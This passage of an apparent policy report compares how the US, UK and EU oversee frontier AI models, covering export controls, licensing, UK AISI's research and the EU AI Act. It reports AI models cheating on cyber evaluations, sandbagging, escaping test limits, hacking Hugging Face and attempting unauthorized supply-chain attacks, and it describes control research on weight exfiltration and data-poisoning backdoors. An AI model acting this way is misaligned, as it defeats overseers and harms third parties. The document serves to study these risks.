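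Lawyers have questioned whether export controls can apply to a chatbot. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, a user with access to a model can potentially obtain sensitive outputs, but those outputs do not exist until the model generates them, and the Commerce Department's export bureau has said that potential access does not count as releasing technology. Another option would have been to put the models on the official list of controlled items. A Biden-era rule would have created a category for model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. The controls lasted only 18 days, so a court may never decide whether they were legal.

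### GPT-5.6 and licensing in practice

On June 26, while the controls on Anthropic were still in force, OpenAI confirmed that it would initially release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organizations that the federal government had vetted. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributed the decision to pressure from the administration. The government published no test result to justify its request. Since it vetted the customers, it was probably most concerned about who would get the model, although concern about access usually starts from a belief about what the model can do.

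The request also came before the government's testing system was ready, since agencies had until the start of August to carry out Executive Order 14409. Reddy argues in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the government used this voluntary system within weeks to shape the release of two of the most powerful models. This conflates the voluntary system with a separate power, because the letter to Anthropic was compulsory and rested on export law.

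Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, October), calls the result a de facto licensing system. Conner notes that because the framework is still unpublished, outsiders do not know which models it covers, who may read it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* similarly calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

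In law, a license is permission to do something that would otherwise be illegal. The executive order created no such requirement, and Just Security argues that it could not have done so without invoking an existing statute or getting a new one from Congress. Nothing made public suggests that OpenAI would have broken the law by releasing GPT-5.6 to everyone. But two weeks before the government made its request, OpenAI had seen the Commerce Department take a competitor's models off the market in a single evening. That made the request difficult to refuse, which is the best argument for calling the arrangement licensing.

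### State laws that start from the developer

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, regulate the companies that build the models. Both require large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Developers have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York.

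SB 53 defines catastrophic risk the same way whether or not a foreign adversary is involved. The risk is that a model contributes to large-scale harm, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident, by helping someone with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. A company's framework under the law must explain how the company protects unreleased model weights from insiders as well as outsiders, and how it handles dangers from using a model internally.

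| | Pentagon designation | June 12 letter | GPT-5.6 request | SB 53 and RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject of assessment | The company's conduct | Foreign access | Probably access | The developer's safety practices |
| Published criteria | A broad statutory definition | No threshold for AI models | None | Yes, in the statute |
| Hearing | After the designation took effect | None known beforehand | Private talks | In court, before any fine |
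| Appeal | Federal courts | Very limited | No formal order to appeal | State courts |
| Power to stop a release | Only to the government and its contractors | Yes | Only if the company agrees | No |

Companies have the weakest rights of appeal under export controls, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions from the law that courts normally use to review federal agencies. A company could still bring a constitutional claim. Under the state laws, the attorney general has to sue to collect a fine, which can reach $1 million for a first violation, and the company can defend itself.

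The bottom row counts against the state laws. They offer developers more protection partly because they allow less severe action against developers. Neither law would have let an official take Fable 5 off the market, and Anthropic would probably not have had to report a jailbreak that had not yet hurt anyone. Companies also write their own safety frameworks, so they can meet the publication requirement with a weak one.

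### The government's defense

The government's best argument is that it needs to act quickly, especially in wartime. A state attorney general might take months to bring a case, while a hacker could use a jailbroken model the same day. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the Pentagon's designation, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, adds that a supplier with control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty, and that Lin gave this too little weight. This argument does not depend on believing that Anthropic would commit sabotage.

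Urgency is a better explanation for the June letter than for the designation. Hegseth allowed the military to keep using Claude for up to six months after calling it a security risk. He may have had no choice, since an army cannot replace software during a war without some disruption, but six months was also long enough to hear Anthropic's side before making the designation.

The government can also defend secrecy in the June case. Officials had reason to keep a working jailbreak from attackers, and if spies had learned that China or Russia planned to use Fable 5, they may also have had a source to protect. Officials could still have published the threshold they applied without explaining how to get past the safeguards. Secrecy is a poor excuse for the Pentagon's failure to warn Anthropic, because the Pentagon filed its entire record of the decision on the public docket and offered no evidence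 that sensitive information had prevented a warning.

The administration can fairly add that Congress has never passed a law on when to block a dangerous American model, so officials had to use the powers they had. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026). But the administration is partly responsible for the lack of a law because, as Transformer points out, it has long opposed licensing AI. It may also prefer informal controls because it can drop them quickly if they start to help China. On June 30, Stratfor warned that limits on American models could help Chinese rivals win, and Lutnick announced on X the end of the controls on Anthropic.

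## The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute and threat assessments

The British government took "safety" out of the name of its AI institute four months before the Trump administration replaced the US AI Safety Institute with CAISI. Both governments said they wanted to concentrate on national security. But most of the frontier models that UK AISI tests come from American companies, so they are foreign but made in an allied country.

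### What the government dropped, added and kept

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, ruled out a focus on "bias or freedom of speech". It also announced a new team on criminal misuse, working with the Home Office, and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change", which suggests that it was not giving up a whole subject.

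In its published priorities, though, the institute had already dropped most of its work on bias before it was renamed. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper from the science and technology department (DSIT), listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the things to test. In February 2024, the AI Safety Institute (2024) described an experiment in which a language model gave career advice to invented teenagers. The model recommended becoming a diplomat to a teenager who liked French and history 93% of the time when the parents were affluent, and 13% of the time when they were less affluent. By October 2024, the institute's list of priorities included manipulation and unsafe advice but not bias.

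Ten days after the Munich speech, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, that he had told the institute to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed", because "a security risk is a security risk, no matter where it comes from". A ministerial statement the same day, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), praised American companies for taking security seriously but called for scrutiny of all models regardless of origin. Kyle also warned in both documents that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

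Kyle wanted to protect citizens from "those who would look to use AI against our institutions", and he wanted democracies to keep their lead in AI. But he didn't limit any kind of test to adversaries' systems, whereas the US Commerce Department limited its backdoor tests to them that June.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group, was more worried about the new defense partner. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, the group took the partnership as a sign that the government was turning toward military and security uses of frontier AI, which it considers dangerous in themselves because the models have cyber vulnerabilities. A wide research agenda would not fully address this concern, because an institute could study every risk that a chatbot poses to the public and still be reluctant to criticize a ministry it works with.

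The press release announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services. This raised a similar question about companies, because the government became a potential customer of a company whose models its institute tests.

### The research agenda before and after

The institute published a detailed agenda, *Our Research Agenda*, in May 2025, three months after the renaming. The table compares this agenda with the plans from 2023 and 2024.

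| Subject | 2023–24 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber, chemical and biological misuse | Main areas of misuse testing | Still main areas |
| Other crime | Little beyond cybercrime | Own area |
| Loss of control | Evaluation area | Evaluation area, plus separate work on control and alignment |
| Safeguards | Evaluation area | Continued, with more work on open-weight models |
| Manipulation of users | Part of societal impacts | Own area |
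| Effects on jobs, markets and infrastructure | Some study of how people use AI | Own area, new in 2025 |
| Bias and discrimination | Tested at first, off the list by October 2024 | Absent |

The founding paper also mentioned privacy, which has no area of its own in the 2025 agenda. Otherwise, the institute was studying more subjects after the renaming than before.

Work on AI systems that resist human control expanded the most. For example, to find out whether a model could copy itself across the internet, researchers broke that ability into smaller ones and built 50 tasks to test them. In one task, a model has to smuggle out a copy of a model's weights while doing a legitimate job, without another AI noticing.

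The institute also planned to test for sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do or would do. A model might recognize a test and deliberately do badly. It might behave well until a date by which it expects testing to be over. Or it might misbehave so rarely that evaluators miss it. If a model misbehaves in one run out of 1,000, there is about a 61% chance (0.999^500) that 500 independent test runs all look normal, whether the model is American or Chinese.

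Control researchers assume that a model may have bad intentions and study whether its developer could still stop it. They build computing systems like those AI companies use internally, then give an AI agent an ordinary programming job and a secret second one, such as stealing model weights or passwords, starting an unauthorized copy of itself, or sabotaging safety research. They measure how often monitoring catches the secret task. This is one of the few government research programs that deal directly with internal deployment, when a company uses a model on its own systems.

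The institute's published agenda covers data poisoning by third parties, and in October 2025 the institute reported with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute that planting a backdoor this way may be easier than researchers had believed. This research would help against the Chinese intelligence officers Banerjee and Aarne describe. But the agenda has no project on a chief executive who orders a backdoor in the company's own model, even though the founding paper's foreword warned that AI could concentrate unaccountable power in a few hands. The institute says it cannot publish the full scope of its research, so it may be studying this threat privately.

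### Money and publications

Grants are a rough measure of whether the institute acted on its agenda. In February 2026 it announced the first 60 grants from its Alignment Project, which by then had £27 million, including money from partners. A year earlier it had chosen 20 projects on societal resilience, with grants of up to £200,000 each, for a total of at most £4 million. By that measure, outside research on alignment got much more money than outside research on societal effects.

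The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists 41 posts on its website from January to October 26, 2026. By main subject, about 11 concern models that cheat, escape, sabotage or otherwise evade control, nine concern cyber capabilities or fraud, and four concern how people use AI or how it affects them. Of the 25 listed posts from before the institute was renamed, only two were mainly about loss of control or AI that automates AI research.

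This count gives a short announcement the same weight as a year of research, and another reader would sort some posts differently. The institute also withholds most of its work on biological and chemical weapons, so its posts understate how much it does on hostile misuse. But withholding can't explain why it published so much more on loss of control, and the new name probably can't either. Models became much better at acting on their own during those two years, which gave researchers more to study.

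The British case is therefore good evidence that a security label doesn't have to narrow the range of threats a body studies. The only clear loss was work on bias, and that loss began before the renaming. The case is weaker evidence that the label is harmless, because the institute already had staff who cared about loss of control and ministers who told Parliament that it was part of the job. A new body with the same name might have focused on hacking and never broadened its work. Kyle's instruction to test models from everywhere probably matters more than the name, because it is the part of the mandate that differs most from CAISI's.

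### What the tests have found

For its first two years, the AI Security Institute mostly kept its results within government and the AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 models. That month it published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public analysis of how the results had changed over time. The report covers cyber, chemical and biological abilities, but also safeguards, loss of control and effects on society.

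Posts about particular models are more revealing because they name the developer. Chinese models appear in two posts from July 2026, both about cyber capabilities. One reports the institute's joint test of Kimi K3 with CAISI. The other compares open-weight and closed models, and reports a narrower gap than the six to ten months the institute had measured through most of 2025.

The institute has assessed American models in more ways. It tested Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 for cyber capabilities, and three Claude models, one of them before release, for misalignment. In July 2026 it reported cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. On September 28 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or services they rely on. CAISI has published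 nothing comparable about an American model since it replaced the AI Safety Institute.

The institute also reported a failure during one of its own routine cyber tests in 2026, when AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". It tightened the security of its testing environment, and on October 23 it published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted an unauthorized supply-chain attack. The model came from an allied country and a British government laboratory was running it, so an assessment limited to hostile actors would have missed the danger.

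### Access to an ally's models

The companies that the institute tests helped prompt its creation. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), it grew out of a 2023 meeting at which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Prime Minister Rishi Sunak how quickly AI was advancing. The companies then voluntarily gave the institute access to models.

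That access lets the institute do things an ordinary customer can't, such as examine an unreleased model or attack an early version of a safeguard while there is still time to fix it. In exchange, the institute gives up some control over what the public learns. In 2024 it said it aimed to publish only a selection of its results, leaving out proprietary and sensitive material. Like CAISI, it risks losing access if it annoys a developer, although the GPT-6 Astra report suggests that this risk doesn't always stop it from publishing unwelcome findings.

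In September 2026, the supply of models to the institute faltered. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on September 9 that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described a second such case later that month. By then, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported, the White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British did, "because they're American companies".

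The dispute seems to have been short. On October 12 the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute would keep its pre-release access to models (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). But Narayan could only report that the arrangement would continue, because Britain had no law to enforce it.

Losing this access would distort the institute's work even if its mandate stayed the same. Its staff could still download open-weight Chinese models immediately but would have to wait for the American models. Someone counting the tests might then wrongly conclude that Britain had adopted foreign-adversary framing.

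The government has looked for other partners. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said Britain would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). These countries can share methods and staff, but not unreleased American models.

### Assessments that start from hostile actors

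Other British bodies do begin with enemies. Three documents from 2025 show how far their lists of threat sources differ from the institute's.

| Document | Main threat sources | Place of AI |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Strategy | Hostile states, terrorists and organized criminals | Mainly a technology in which Britain needs to stay competitive |
| National Cyber Security Centre's assessment to 2027 | State and non-state hackers, including criminals | A tool for attackers, and a new target for them |
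| National Risk Register | Hostile states, terrorists and criminals, plus accidents and natural hazards | Mostly a long-term influence on other risks |

The National Security Strategy of June 2025 is Britain's closest counterpart to the American *Annual Threat Assessment*. It names Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, and treats Russia as the most pressing military danger. It warns about Chinese spying and interference but supports continued trade with China. One would expect any national security strategy to name hostile states, so this is weak evidence about how Britain sees AI in particular.

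The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, published *Impact of AI on Cyber Threat from Now to 2027* in May 2025. It distinguishes attackers largely by skill. The center expected highly capable states to benefit most from AI, but it also expected AI tools to spread to a wider range of state and non-state hackers. It warned, too, that developers rushing to release a leading model might neglect security. An assessment organized around attackers can therefore still assign some responsibility to a domestic or allied company.

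The center judged fully automated, advanced cyberattacks unlikely before 2027. By spring 2026, UK AISI had seen two models complete one of its multi-step attack simulations. Success in a simulation doesn't quite refute the forecast, but it shows why forecasters need to regularly test the models attackers might use.

The National Risk Register, the public version of the government's list of emergencies, is the broadest of the three. It includes both malicious risks and, as a separate category, accidents and natural hazards, so a power cut counts whether a saboteur or a storm causes it. But it deals mostly with sudden emergencies, and the government covers AI mainly in a companion analysis of slower, chronic risks. A model that gradually slipped out of its developer's control would not fit easily into the register until it caused an emergency.

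The cyber center looks at attackers and UK AISI looks at models, and they work together, so it would be unfair to criticize each document for leaving out what another covers. Deliberate wrongdoing by a developer does not fit clearly into either body's work. The cyber assessment treats the developer as careless at worst, and the institute's agenda treats the developer mostly as someone who might lose control.

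### Testing without the power to act

UK AISI can find a dangerous fault in an AI system but can't order anyone to fix it. According to its founding paper, it would not certify any system as safe or take responsibility for release decisions.

The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised to go further, with "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted in oliritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. Labour won that year's election but had passed no such law by late 2026. Westminster Brief reports that Narayan defended the existing approach in the Commons in May 2026, citing the institute's expertise, a growing private market for checking AI systems and "robust regulation at the point of use". Regulation at the point of use means, for instance, that a health regulator deals with AI in hospitals, but it does little about a model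 that causes harm inside the company that built it. Another member then asked whether voluntary commitments were enough, given warnings of existential risk.

Onwurah put a similar question to Narayan on September 4, after OpenAI agents had escaped their test limits and hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked what rules there were for reporting such incidents and whether the government was considering statutory requirements. Her other concern, which also had nothing to do with a foreign adversary, was that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, planned to keep chairing a public research agency while taking a lobbying job at Anthropic.

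Parliament has also had trouble overseeing the institute itself. Members investigating AI and the future of the workforce asked in July to meet its staff. In a September letter published by UK Parliament, they complained that the request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The institute then offered a date during a recess. This may have been poor administration, but legislators who can't question an evaluator have to rely on what it chooses to publish.

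The commentator oliritchie argues that Burnham's government should now keep the manifesto promise, because AI models have become powerful enough to warrant regulation in their own right. A law could require developers to submit models before selling them in Britain, which would make access less dependent on the goodwill of American AI companies and the US government. But it would also give companies a reason to delay releasing their models in Britain, or not release them there at all. The United States would probably object, and Britain, with a much smaller market, has less bargaining power than the European Union.

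### Burnham's call for human control

On November 29, 2026, the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that there were "no known methods" for making sure a model "consistently acts as its developers intend", as quoted by Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*. They added that no reliable evidence showed current safety techniques would work on more capable systems. This warning about loss of control came nearly two years after the institute was renamed to include the word "security".

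Burnham took up the warning the next day before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior members of Parliament. He said that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, and that humans must always keep control of it. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails" for a proposed Manchester Compact, which Britain will pursue as president of the G20 in 2027:

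- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Only the last of these is mainly about hostile actors, and it does not specify their nationality. The first three would apply to an American company as much as to a Chinese one. This makes the compact a better fit for the range of threats UK AISI studies, but also harder for Washington to accept. Burnham proposed common rules at the United Nations in September, hours after President Trump told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in superintelligence, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Burnham presented Britain as an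 "honest broker" that is America's closest ally but also works with China.

Burnham was also worried about attackers. He told the committee there was evidence that AI had assisted the previous week's cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The government also announced £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defenses and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. It gave only a combined figure, so we can't tell how much will go to studying loss of control.

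The difference between the two concerns is clearer in the planned laws. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services, data centers and IT providers to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Burnham has so far asked for openness from AI developers whose own models go wrong, and offered them the institute's help.

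## The European Union's risk rules for AI models

The European Union can demand access to AI companies' models and fine a company that refuses, whereas Britain has to ask companies for permission to test their models before release. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, whether its head office is in Paris, San Francisco or Hangzhou. The Act exempts AI used only for military, defense or national security purposes, but otherwise a company's duties depend on what its model can do and how widely it is used.

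### Capability, reach and computing power

The heaviest duties apply to models with systemic risk. The Act defines this as risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities, significantly affects the EU market and can spread at scale. The effect may come from a model's reach or from harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, advanced capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the leading models. The standard therefore rises as models improve.

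Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act adds a numerical test. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, officials presume that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic sums that a computer performs. Researchers commonly estimate this number with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. Each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token and about four more when training adjusts that parameter.

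DeepSeek's V3, the basis for its R1 model, uses about 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training it therefore took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. The Act applies the same numerical test to Chinese and American companies, but the test can still favor one group over the other. American developers with plenty of chips will easily exceed the threshold, while a Chinese developer that trains efficiently, or distills someone else's model, may stay below it.

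The Commission can correct this by designating a model itself. The criteria in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* include the number of parameters, the data and the computing power. Another is reach, which the Commission presumes to be high once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Counting registered users also works better for closed models than for open-weight ones, because a company that downloads a model's weights doesn't necessarily register with its maker.

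Once a model is classified as having systemic risk, its provider has four duties under the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a copy of the law:

- Evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave.
- Assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from its development, release or use.
- Record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.
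- Protect the model and the computers it runs on from attack.

### The safety chapter of the Code of Practice

The Act doesn't explain in detail how to do any of this. Companies can show that they comply by following the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The code is voluntary, but a company that rejects it has to satisfy the Commission some other way.

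Signatories must always assess four risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm.** A model might help someone obtain or use such weapons, or contribute to an accident.
- **Loss of control.** A model might escape human direction, for example by copying itself or resisting changes to its goals.
- **Cyber offense.** A model might make large, sophisticated attacks possible, for example by finding software flaws automatically.
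- **Harmful manipulation.** A model might distort the beliefs or behavior of large populations or important decision-makers.

None of these definitions names a country. They would cover manipulation by Russian intelligence, a French political party or the company that made the model. Signatories also have to look for other systemic risks, and the examples include discrimination, threats to privacy and concentration of power. But signatories decide for themselves which of these risks their models pose.

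For each risk, a company works out how harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. It compares the result with limits set in advance, leaving a safety margin, and can go ahead with the model only if the risk is acceptable. The company chooses the limits but has to justify them to the AI Office.

The security rules are more specific about who might attack. Every signatory must protect its unreleased models against outsiders comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. This description closely matches the third of five levels of attacker in a 2024 report on model weights by RAND, an American research organization. The two higher levels cover operations by capable states. American officials usually name a foreign state first, whereas the code explicitly requires protection against non-state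 outsiders and insiders and leaves each company to decide whether to expect other attackers.

The definition of insiders is unusually broad, covering disgruntled employees, industrial spies, senior management and AI models themselves. Companies must check the backgrounds of staff who could access the model weights, look for tampering in training data, and keep models in isolated environments so that they can't copy themselves elsewhere.

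| Threat source | Treatment in the safety chapter |
|---|---|
| Foreign state | No explicit minimum; each company decides whether to expect one |
| Foreign developer | Same commitments as any other signatory |
| Criminal or terrorist group | Misuse for weapons and cyberattacks; theft by a well-equipped team |
| Domestic developer | Senior managers count as possible insiders; concentration of power is an example of a risk |
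| Domestic agency | Companies describe how governments influence their release decisions |
| The AI system itself | Loss of control, self-copying and sabotage |

The fourth row comes close to Banerjee and Aarne's case of an executive who orders a backdoor. Samwald and colleagues also require companies to tell the AI Office which principles a model should follow, so the executive would have to deceive a regulator as well as customers. But such executives also approve the company's security plan, and background checks on junior engineers do little about a dishonest chief executive.

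Open-weight models create another weakness. A company doesn't have to follow the security rules for a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public. This exemption makes sense because a thief could download the better model instead. But each release like GLM-5.3 may free developers in Europe and America from protecting weaker models, even if those models have abilities that the public one lacks.

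### Models that stay inside the company

The code covers internal deployment. Signatories promise to assess models they are developing or using, as well as those they sell, and to stop using a model if its risks are unacceptable. They must also report how they have used a model to build, supervise or test other models.

The reach of the law itself is less clear. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, calls this a structural gap. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in summer 2026 were in internal testing, and according to the commentary, OpenAI did not intend to release the model involved.

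The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) addresses some internal uses. It explains that a model also counts as being on the market if its provider builds it into a system that the provider offers or puts into service. An exception for internal processes applies only if the use isn't essential to serving customers, doesn't affect anyone's rights and doesn't involve a model with systemic risk. A frontier model fails the last condition, so its developer can't use the exception.

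No court has settled whether the Act applies to a model used in research before its release. The Act defines "putting into service" as supply or use in the EU, and a model in a safety test may not count as in service. An American company could argue that a model writing code in San Francisco is neither supplied nor used in the EU. The Commission could reply that Article 55 requires companies to assess risks from a model's development, and that this duty would mean little if it began only at release.

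### Who signed

Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral. The later list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* has 21 full signatories, including Anthropic, plus Elon Musk's xAI, which signed only the safety chapter.

Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Companies that signed could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

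TechInformed noted that no Chinese company was among the first signatories. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu are also missing from the later list. The Act still binds them if they offer models in the EU, but the AI Office will probably learn most about the companies that agreed to send it detailed reports, and nearly all of the largest of those are American.

### Enforcement since August 2026

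The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, examine a model, order changes, restrict access to the EU market and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes another regulation, which took effect on August 10. The regulation covers how companies must give the Commission access to a model and how the Commission selects independent experts.

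EU legislators had also just amended the Act through a regulation published on July 24 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The regulation did not change the definition in Article 51. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), it gave the AI Office sole authority over most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and the power to inspect premises. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the office will receive serious incident reports about the systems it supervises.

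The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their Article 55 duties. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the Commission mainly wanted to know how companies stop people or AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access outside evaluators get and how companies monitor models after release. More than 30 companies received separate requests about copyright.

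The Commission did not name the companies that received the safety questions, but in October Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that both had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office had found insufficient. Besides the Hugging Face attack, the Commission was looking into an Anthropic model that had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. The European Commission reported that the Act's panel of independent scientists held a special meeting on October 9 about loss-of-control incidents and self-improving AI.

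The first known safety case under these rules concerns American companies and AI systems that acted without permission. A regulator focused on China would probably have started elsewhere. But the incidents were already public, so the case doesn't show that the AI Office would have found a similar problem by itself.

The AI Office has few staff to evaluate models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that does this work. Pisonero Hernández reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on safety. To add expertise, the Commission invited bids in 2025 for about €9 million of technical help, with separate contracts for each of the code's four risks, for wider social risks and for tools to test agents. It did not organize any of these contracts around a foreign country.

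### EU reports on foreign manipulation and cyberattacks

Other parts of the EU do name foreign actors. The EU's diplomatic service, the European External Action Service, publishes regular reports on "foreign information manipulation and interference". Its March 2025 report covered 505 incidents involving about 38,000 online channels and focused on Russia and China. The service's definition covers manipulative, intentional and coordinated behavior, most of it legal, by foreign actors and their proxies. It would therefore include a German influencer secretly working for Moscow but not one secretly working for a German party.

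In November 2025 the Commission and the diplomatic service presented the European Democracy Shield, a plan to protect elections and public debate. The plan, which features Russia prominently, created a center where EU countries can share information about manipulation. Some of its measures, such as support for fact-checkers and independent media, would help against false claims from anywhere.

Domestic manipulation gets less systematic study. The EU appears to have no official yearly count of it comparable to the diplomatic service's reports. There are good reasons for this. National parties have a right to campaign, and a Brussels agency that listed their misleading claims could itself threaten free debate. A diplomatic service is also the wrong body to keep such a count.

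The EU mostly deals with domestic manipulation through general rules. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess risks to elections, whoever causes them. The AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is intended to influence how people vote, which would cover both domestic and foreign campaigns. But the Omnibus postponed the duties for these systems from August 2026 to December 2027.

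Romania's 2024 presidential election shows how hard it can be to separate foreign interference from domestic interference. The constitutional court annulled the first round in December after intelligence agencies described a coordinated TikTok campaign that had helped the far-right candidate Călin Georgescu. Officials suspected Russia. Later that month, the Romanian investigative outlet Snoop reported that tax officials had traced payments for part of the promotion to the National Liberal Party, a domestic rival. The party may not have intended to help Georgescu, and the report doesn't rule out a Russian role. But an analyst who looked only for foreign money would have missed part of the campaign. The Commission's investigation of TikTok could cover both foreign and domestic activity because it concerned the platform's duties.

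The EU cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also organizes its work around attackers. Its 2025 threat report covered 4,875 incidents from July 2024 to June 2025 and grouped attackers mainly into criminals, state-aligned hackers, and hacktivists, who attack for a political cause. Hacktivists caused most of the incidents, usually by flooding websites with traffic, but only about 2% of their attacks disrupted a service. Counting incidents would therefore greatly overstate their importance compared with spies. None of the categories obviously fits the Hugging Face attack, in which no person chose the victim.

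In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, which presented the Commission's plan on cybersecurity and AI, Virkkunen instead warned that AI can write attack code in minutes or hours, while a major software flaw can cost over €1 million on the grey market. Cheaper attacks would help every kind of attacker.

### Dependence on American and Chinese suppliers

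Europeans also worry about suppliers that do nothing malicious. In his 2024 report on European competitiveness, Mario Draghi estimated that the EU relies on foreign countries for more than 80% of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. Much of this comes from the United States. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told French senators under oath that he could not guarantee that American authorities would never get French data without French approval.

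A year later, the US Commerce Department's order to Anthropic gave Europeans a more direct reason for concern. European customers also lost access to Fable 5, and no European government had a say. Even European cyber defense depends partly on American decisions, since Pisonero Hernández reported that ENISA got access to Mythos because Anthropic offered it.

A European company that downloads an open-weight Chinese model can keep using it whatever the Chinese government decides, but can't easily tell whether it contains a hidden fault. A buyer who worries most about losing access might prefer the Chinese model, while one who worries about sabotage might prefer an American model or pay more for a European one.

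The usual proposal is to build more European AI. This would give governments an alternative in a crisis, and European regulators could inspect the developer more easily, though its models would need the same tests as foreign ones. The proposal could also leave hospitals and cyber defenders with weaker tools for years. European suppliers stand to gain from it, just as American developers benefit from warnings about DeepSeek.

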